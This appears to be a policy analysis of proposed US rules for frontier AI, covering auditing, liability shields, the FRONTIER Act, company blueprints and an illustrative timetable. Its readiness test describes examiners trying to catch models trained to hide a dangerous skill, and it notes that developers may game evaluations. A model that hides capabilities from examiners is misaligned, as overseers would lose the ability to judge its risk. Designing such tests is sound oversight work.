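SB 53 does not require an audit, so a developer can avoid strict scrutiny in California by not commissioning one. A developer that wants a certificate has a reason to look for the most lenient verifier. The state can counter this by rechecking verifiers' work and withdrawing their designation, much as the accounting board inspects audit firms.

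### Should a certified company be safe from lawsuits?

The original SB 813 offered developers substantial protection from liability if they had their models certified. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this protection as civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* described it as an affirmative defence, which a company has to raise and prove in court. Xinhua's account of the enacted law mentions neither.

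Ball argues for legal protection for developers partly because negligence depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable. A railway can go wrong in a limited number of ways, but people can use general intelligence for almost anything, so a court might find almost any misuse foreseeable. Ball also points to the 1980s, when uncertainty about lawsuits made it hard for makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment to afford or obtain insurance. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts would set few precedents on what developers must do.

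The shield would also make a false certificate more valuable. Suppose a company would have to spend $20 million to meet a standard, and the fine for failing is $3 million. It would rather pay the fine than comply, and would offer at most $3 million for a false pass. Now suppose certification saves it $30 million in expected lawsuit costs. The company now has a good reason to meet the standard honestly, but it would also pay almost $20 million for a false pass. Whether the shield improves safety therefore depends on how hard it is to corrupt the auditor, so a legislature should have repeat checks working before it offers the shield.

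If a compliance audit were enough to earn legal protection, people harmed because a company's promises were too weak could lose their claim against it. Protection could instead require an adequacy review and cover only the risks that the review examined. Alternatively, every claim could be subject to the rebuttable presumption that Ball suggests for the largest harms, so people could still sue over dangers that the auditor missed.

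### Separating standards, equipment and evaluation

Hassabis's standards body would do much of this work under one roof. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in July, think an industry-funded body under federal oversight could work. But they identify five questions that the plan leaves open:

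- **Independence:** Companies would be paying for their own evaluation, as bond issuers pay for ratings. Even a board with a public majority can drift if its public members develop conflicts of interest.
- **National security:** Access to every laboratory's unreleased models would make the body a target for spies. If intelligence agencies took control to protect it, the public could lose sight of its work.
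- **Legitimacy:** Allied governments may not trust an American body that the industry funds, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
- **Access and talent:** Companies now decide what outsiders see, one release at a time, and employ many of the people qualified to test it.
- **Measurement:** Tests become too easy, results carry unreported uncertainty, and models change after certification.

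Nguyen and colleagues' main proposal is to separate three jobs. People who receive no money from AI companies would write the specifications for what counts as "safe" and "tested". The industry would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would do the evaluations, for example an organisation experienced in classified research, such as RAND, paired with one that specialises in civil rights, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

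This would stop a company from weakening a standard by threatening to cut its author's budget. It would also let the industry contribute where its engineers are most useful, although whoever builds the equipment can still influence what it measures. Nguyen and colleagues don't say where the neutral funding for specifications would come from. They want companies to commit money together with access, including access to internal models, for several years so that neither can be "quietly withdrawn". A compulsory fee and a legal right of access would be more secure than an agreement that companies can decline to renew.

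Under the labs' planned Standards Authority, the industry would write the standards and certify the auditors. A developer's auditor would then depend on the industry for its fee and its permission to work.

### Are there enough auditors?

Audits would need few people. If twelve developers each needed eight specialists for three months a year, the work would occupy the equivalent of 24 full-time auditors, and repeating a fifth of it would add about five more. Continuous monitoring would require more people. But the auditors would need to understand AI training, computer security and biological risks, and they could not own shares in the developer or hope to work there. Nguyen and colleagues expect skilled testers to be the scarcest resource.

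No existing type of firm has all the necessary skills. Large accounting firms know how to sample records and document their findings, but most have less experience testing models for dangerous capabilities. Some also do business with developers. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and Deloitte agreed in 2025 to provide Anthropic's Claude to about 470,000 staff. Non-profit evaluators such as METR know the models better but are small. Security companies can try to break into a developer's systems, but few could judge the developer's biological tests. A joint team could cover these gaps if one organisation took responsibility for the conclusion.

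Low fees could make the shortage worse. Many of Gujarat's most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stable careers, scholarships in return for public service, and rules on conflicts of interest, so that evaluators don't treat the job as a step towards working at a frontier company.

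Audit firms are also harder to discipline when there are few of them. Gujarat's experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, so the board could have removed a dishonest one without disrupting the system. If only three firms could audit frontier developers and one lost its licence, the other two might not have enough staff to take on its clients. Regulators would be tempted to fine the firm instead, which would weaken the threat of losing a licence that keeps auditors honest. Until more firms qualify, a government would need enough examiners of its own to take over the audits of any firm it suspends.

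## What would make a promised move to binding rules credible?

A promise to make a safety standard binding is credible if developers can expect it to be kept even after the people who made it have left office or changed their minds. The September accord and the Hassabis proposal fall well short, because neither is backed by a law or a date. Several plans published since June 2026 do better. One is a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, but it would end state safety laws a year before its own main duties began.

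### Ten conditions

Congress would need to pass the law before the trial starts. Ministers in Australia and Britain said they would legislate later, and other ministers then dropped the idea. The law can require developers to submit their models for testing during the trial, but leave meeting the pass mark voluntary until the test has proved reliable.

The law also needs a deadline for the rule to take effect, because a rule that takes effect only once the test is ready may never do so. The deadline should be in the statute, so that officials can't suspend the rule as the Pentagon suspended its cybersecurity certification.

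The regulator should publish its readiness tests before the trial produces any results, so that neither side can later pick the measure that suits it. Whoever judges the results should have no stake in the outcome, which rules out the developers and the people who designed the test.

During the trial, a developer should face penalties for misleading examiners, refusing them access or breaking its own safety framework, even though a bad test result has no legal effect yet. These duties should cover models that a company uses only internally. They should also apply to companies that would never have volunteered. Otherwise, those companies would benefit from staying out, and the trial would show little about how they would behave.

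Examiners need funding before the binding duties take effect. The obvious federal examiner is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models for developers that agree to it. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing. By the earlier estimate, auditing twelve developers would take about 29 full-time specialists. At an assumed $500,000 each in pay and overheads, they would cost $14.5 million, nearly all of CAISI's budget, excluding computing time. Compulsory fees of about $1.2 million per developer could cover that staff cost.

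State law should remain in force until an equivalent federal duty takes effect, so that developers are always bound by one or the other. ARI goes further and would not let a federal law that fails ARI's minimum conditions preempt any state law.

The last two conditions matter most after the rules become binding. The regulator needs to be able to revise its tests without a new act of Congress, but only through a public procedure, so that it can't quietly weaken them. If the regulator blocks a model's release, the developer needs a quick way to challenge the decision in court. Otherwise, officials could use this power to punish a company they disliked, and developers would have good reason to fight the law.

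### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, a developer's duties grow with its size.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
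| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed private body to review whether its safeguards are adequate |

A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and write rules for licensing the private reviewers. Most penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored a duty for 90 days could owe $90 million. The bill treats any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, whether or not it injures anyone, so it would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which California's law did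 not cover.

The size thresholds leave a gap because a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A company that spent $5 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would need no framework and no auditor, even though outsiders know least about companies that keep their best models to themselves. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but never lower them, even if cheaper training methods made smaller developers dangerous.

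A large developer must hire its first compliance auditor within a year of enactment. The duty to hire an adequacy reviewer has no fixed date. It begins one year after the under secretary first licenses a reviewer with the capacity to take on the work, so it would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. If the licensing rules took six months and the first licence another six, developers would have to hire a reviewer by month 24, and the first report could arrive as late as month 30.

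Under the bill, a reviewer would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could be lenient. If a model had expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $10 billion, and the model would pass. If a model failed, its developer would have 14 days to describe the corrections it had made or intended to make. The bill has no penalty for failing the review itself, and the developer could still release the model.

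The secretary of commerce would need an emergency order to stop a model, and such an order would require an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, while a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could demand a hearing inside the department, but no court could review the order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. In return, the bill would bar every other federal official, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That should rule out another improvised freeze like the one in June, unless officials gave a different reason for it.

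The bill's treatment of state law is its weakest part. From the day it passed, no state could enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the California, New York and Illinois acts as examples of what the clause is aimed at, so the word "new" does not seem to spare existing laws. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could no longer make developers follow their frameworks, but the federal duty to follow them would not start until 1 March 2028. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal law, but this would not help until that duty began.

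The bill also appropriates no money. Its fees cover only the cost of registering developers, so the department would have to fund licensing reviewers, reading incident reports and preparing emergency orders from whatever Congress gave it each year.

### The developers' blueprints and Cantwell's outline

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal policy in June 2026. All three accept that developers should publish safety frameworks and let outsiders check them. They differ on when stricter checks would begin and whether anyone could stop a release.

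Anthropic (2026) proposes the firmest deadline. Within six months of enactment, each covered developer would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's latest risk report, noting any disagreements. The plan covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test means the plan would cover a company with large spending and no sales, which the FRONTIER Act does not.

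Anthropic offers legislators several options for blocking a model. A government agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access, or if an assessment found a significant catastrophic risk. It could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer corrected the fault, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law might require the agency to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself, and might forbid it to act on its own estimate of the risk. The second safeguard would prevent the agency from acting, under this part of the law, on a danger that it had spotted but every evaluator had missed. Anthropic also suggests that legislators could start with a lighter version and revisit the choice later, but sets no date for doing so.

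OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". It doesn't specify who would decide that CAISI had reached that point. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. If the law allowed 30 days and CAISI needed 45, developers could release every model before its evaluation was finished. A Congress that underfunded CAISI would therefore in effect cancel the requirement. OpenAI does ask Congress to fund CAISI properly, and it also proposes yearly compliance audits, which don't depend on CAISI's testing capacity.

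The second step is vaguest in Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Its industry-funded regulator would first oversee annual "procedural" audits of whether companies followed their own frameworks. Companies could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the regulator in confidence. "In the longer term", once the regulator had adopted technical standards, developers "could be required" to pass audits against them. A company could therefore sincerely support the plan and still be following only its own rules ten years later. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary when he introduced the plan (Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*).

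Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined a stricter approach on 7 October. Under the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), experts at the standards agency NIST would write enforceable standards, and no covered model could be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. Open-source models would have specialised standards. The framework is close to the final step of the Hassabis plan, but it skips the voluntary trial. That makes the quality of the first standards much more important, because a poor one would immediately affect which models reached the market. The framework is a set of principles, so a bill would still have to supply the dates, budgets and procedures.

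### ARI's rising minimum

The most complete design is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August. It would cover any developer that has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and has trained or begun to train a model using 10²⁶ operations. Each developer would publish a framework covering five areas: biological, nuclear and similar weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and models that act outside human control.

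A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle, drawing on companies' best practice, government tests and independent research. Each new set would have to protect the public at least as well as the last, though the regulator could relax a technical requirement if better methods made it unnecessary. This rule would stop the kind of retreat that companies have made from their own frameworks. It could also cause long disputes, because nobody can yet measure safety well enough to show that two different safeguards protect the public equally.

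ARI's answer to the shortage of auditors is to start with government examiners and bring in private firms only when enough of them are ready. For checks on whether developers follow their frameworks, the change would take place in three phases:

1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. In each risk area, the government examines the developer, and so does one accredited private auditor that the developer chooses.
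3. Two private auditors examine the developer in each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

A risk area would move to the next phase only when a named official certified, against fixed criteria, that there were enough accredited auditors for it. If the private market never developed, the government would continue doing the examinations. It would keep doing a share of them in every phase, and it alone would judge whether a framework's contents met the minimum standards. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The third phase resembles the Gujarat reforms, with the useful addition that a lenient auditor's report could be compared with one from an auditor the company did not choose. A marked difference between the two would prompt a review.

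Senior officials could order a developer to halt work on a model or withdraw it if it posed a danger that the standards had not anticipated. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The developer would get a hearing before a judge within days, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could wait more than a month. But three days is very little time to gather evidence about a model that officials may never have tested, so the power would work much better if examiners were already working inside the company.

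Developers would also report every quarter on how far AI had automated their research, including the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of that work's output that humans had checked. They would have four business days to report a major change. California has quarterly summaries but no such updates between them.

The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The Government Accountability Office would review it first. The expiry date should reassure people who fear that a bad law would be permanent. It would also let opponents end the system by doing nothing, as happened when the security rules for chemical plants lapsed in 2023.

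### How the plans compare

The table rates each plan as if legislators or companies had adopted it as written. "Open" means the plan leaves the point undecided. A dash means the condition hardly applies, because the plan gives nobody the power to stop a release.

| Condition | FRONTIER Act | Cantwell | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | ARI | Hassabis | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes | No | No |
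| Fixed latest date | Partly | Open | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Published readiness tests | Partly | Open | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Independent decision-maker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Open | No |
| Early consequences | Yes | Open | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes | No | No |
| Non-signatories and internal use | Partly | Open | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
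| Funded examiners | No | Open | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| State law kept until replaced | No | Open | Yes | Partly | Open | Yes | Open | Yes |
| Rule for revising standards | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Court review | Partly | Open | Yes | – | Open | Yes | Open | – |

ARI's plan is rated only "partly" on having a fixed date because it doesn't say when the first standards must be ready. It also has an advantage in this comparison because it is still a blueprint. The FRONTIER Act has been through drafting and bargaining between the parties, and ARI's plan would probably lose some of its stronger parts in the same process. The ratings shouldn't be added up, because a good rule for revising tests does little to improve a plan with no legal authority.

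The accord leaves state law in place only because the accord has no power to displace it. Its signatories could improve two of its ratings without legislation by publishing the criteria their auditors will use to judge success and by setting a date for deciding whether to write the result into law.

### A timetable with a fallback

An invented act shows how the conditions could fit together. It uses a test like the one Hassabis proposed, in which a model has to pass before release. A panel of scientists with no ties to the developers or the regulator judges whether the test is ready. The panel secretly gives the examiners 50 models that researchers have trained to hide a dangerous skill, mixed with 50 safe ones. The test is ready if the examiners:

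- catch at least 45 of the dangerous models
- wrongly fail no more than five of the safe ones
- finish each model within 30 days.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The act takes effect, and compulsory fees begin to pay for examiners. State laws stay in force. |
| 1 June 2027 | The regulator publishes the readiness criteria after public comment. |
| 1 September 2027 | Developers must publish and follow a framework, report incidents and submit new models for testing, including internal ones. State laws with the same duties give way. Test results have no legal effect yet. |
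| 1 March 2028 | First readiness check. If the test is ready, developers must pass it from 1 June. |
| 1 July 2028 | Second check, if the first one failed. |
| 1 September 2028 | Latest date. Developers must pass the test if it is ready, and must meet the fallback rule if it isn't. |

Suppose the examiners catch 38 of the dangerous models in March and 42 in July. The test has improved but isn't ready, so the fallback rule takes effect on 1 September. Under this rule, a developer must submit a safety case before it releases a model more capable than those the examiners have already seen, or puts one into wide internal use. The examiners have 30 days to accept or reject the case and may take 15 more if they explain why. If they miss the deadline, the developer can go ahead unless a court orders it to wait. If they reject the case, the developer can appeal to the same court. The panel checks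 the test again every six months, and the pass mark replaces the fallback when the test is ready.

The fallback should cost developers more than the test would. If a safety case costs $25 million per model and the test costs $10 million, a developer saves $15 million on each model once the test is ready, so it has a reason to lend the examiners good engineers and hand over its models early. The Hassabis plan gives developers the opposite incentive.

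The deadline for examiners is harder to choose. OpenAI's blueprint would let a release go ahead whenever the government was late, so the public would bear the risk of delay. ARI would put that risk on the developer by halting further development or deployment during a dispute over a safeguard. The 45-day limit in this example is a compromise, but any such number depends on a judgement about whether slow examiners or dangerous releases are the bigger worry.

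### Could the plan survive its critics?

A later Congress can repeal any law, but once a rule is enacted with a future start date, opponents have to pass a bill to stop it, whereas a promise leaves supporters having to pass one to create it. Suppose each side has a 10% chance each year of getting a disputed AI law through Congress and past the president. With only a promise, supporters have about a 27% chance of passing a binding rule within three years. A rule already enacted to take effect in three years has about a 73% chance of surviving until then. Opponents could also cut the regulator's budget, which is much easier than repeal, so funding the regulator through compulsory fees is safer than relying on yearly appropriations.

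The timetable above doesn't force developers to pass a test that doesn't work, because a test that isn't ready by the fixed date never becomes a condition of release. Safety cases replace it, but examiners who can't build a reliable test may also misjudge a long written argument. They could hold back a useful medical model for weeks or let a dangerous model through. Safety cases are therefore worse than a good test, but better than leaving the decision entirely to the company that wants to sell the model.

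Companies may also learn to beat the test. The regulator can keep its questions secret, replace them often, and check a model's behaviour again after release. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single score, and saying plainly that early evaluations justify only provisional confidence. The regulator could also game the readiness check, for instance by planting easy faults to get its test approved, which is why a separate panel would choose the faults. Even then, catching 45 of 50 faults would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 78%, so a pass should never be the only safeguard on a very dangerous model.

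The political objection is the most serious, because most of these conditions need an act of Congress. House leaders would first have to bring a bill to a vote. President Trump still opposed federal legislation in September, and if he vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

### Current prospects

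Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act. It went to two House committees on the day they introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again, so early December leaves very little time to pass it.

The bill has changed once in response to criticism. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws on model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the harm from its preemption outweighed the rest. The July version limits preemption to three functions, which *Congress moves at tech pace the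 FRONTIER Act* contrasts with the draft's "blanket" rule. But the narrower clause, unlike the draft's, has no expiry date.

Preemption is also the most likely basis for a deal. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reports that Trump has urged Congress to override state AI rules, which only a federal law can do. Anthropic would accept limited preemption in exchange for a rigorous federal law, and OpenAI wants a single national framework. Supporters of binding rules can therefore offer the president their support for preemption, but they would lose most of that bargaining power if Congress passed preemption first. A clause that ended each state duty on the day its federal equivalent began would delay preemption by at most a year.

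The executive branch has offered less than once seemed likely. In July, Hassabis told Axios that "the noises I've been hearing are very positive" about his talks with the administration. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. That proposal had stalled by late September. The next opportunity for progress is the task force's report, due by 12 February 2027, shortly after the new Congress meets. The task force could recommend either a bill with a fixed date or waiting to see how the accord works.
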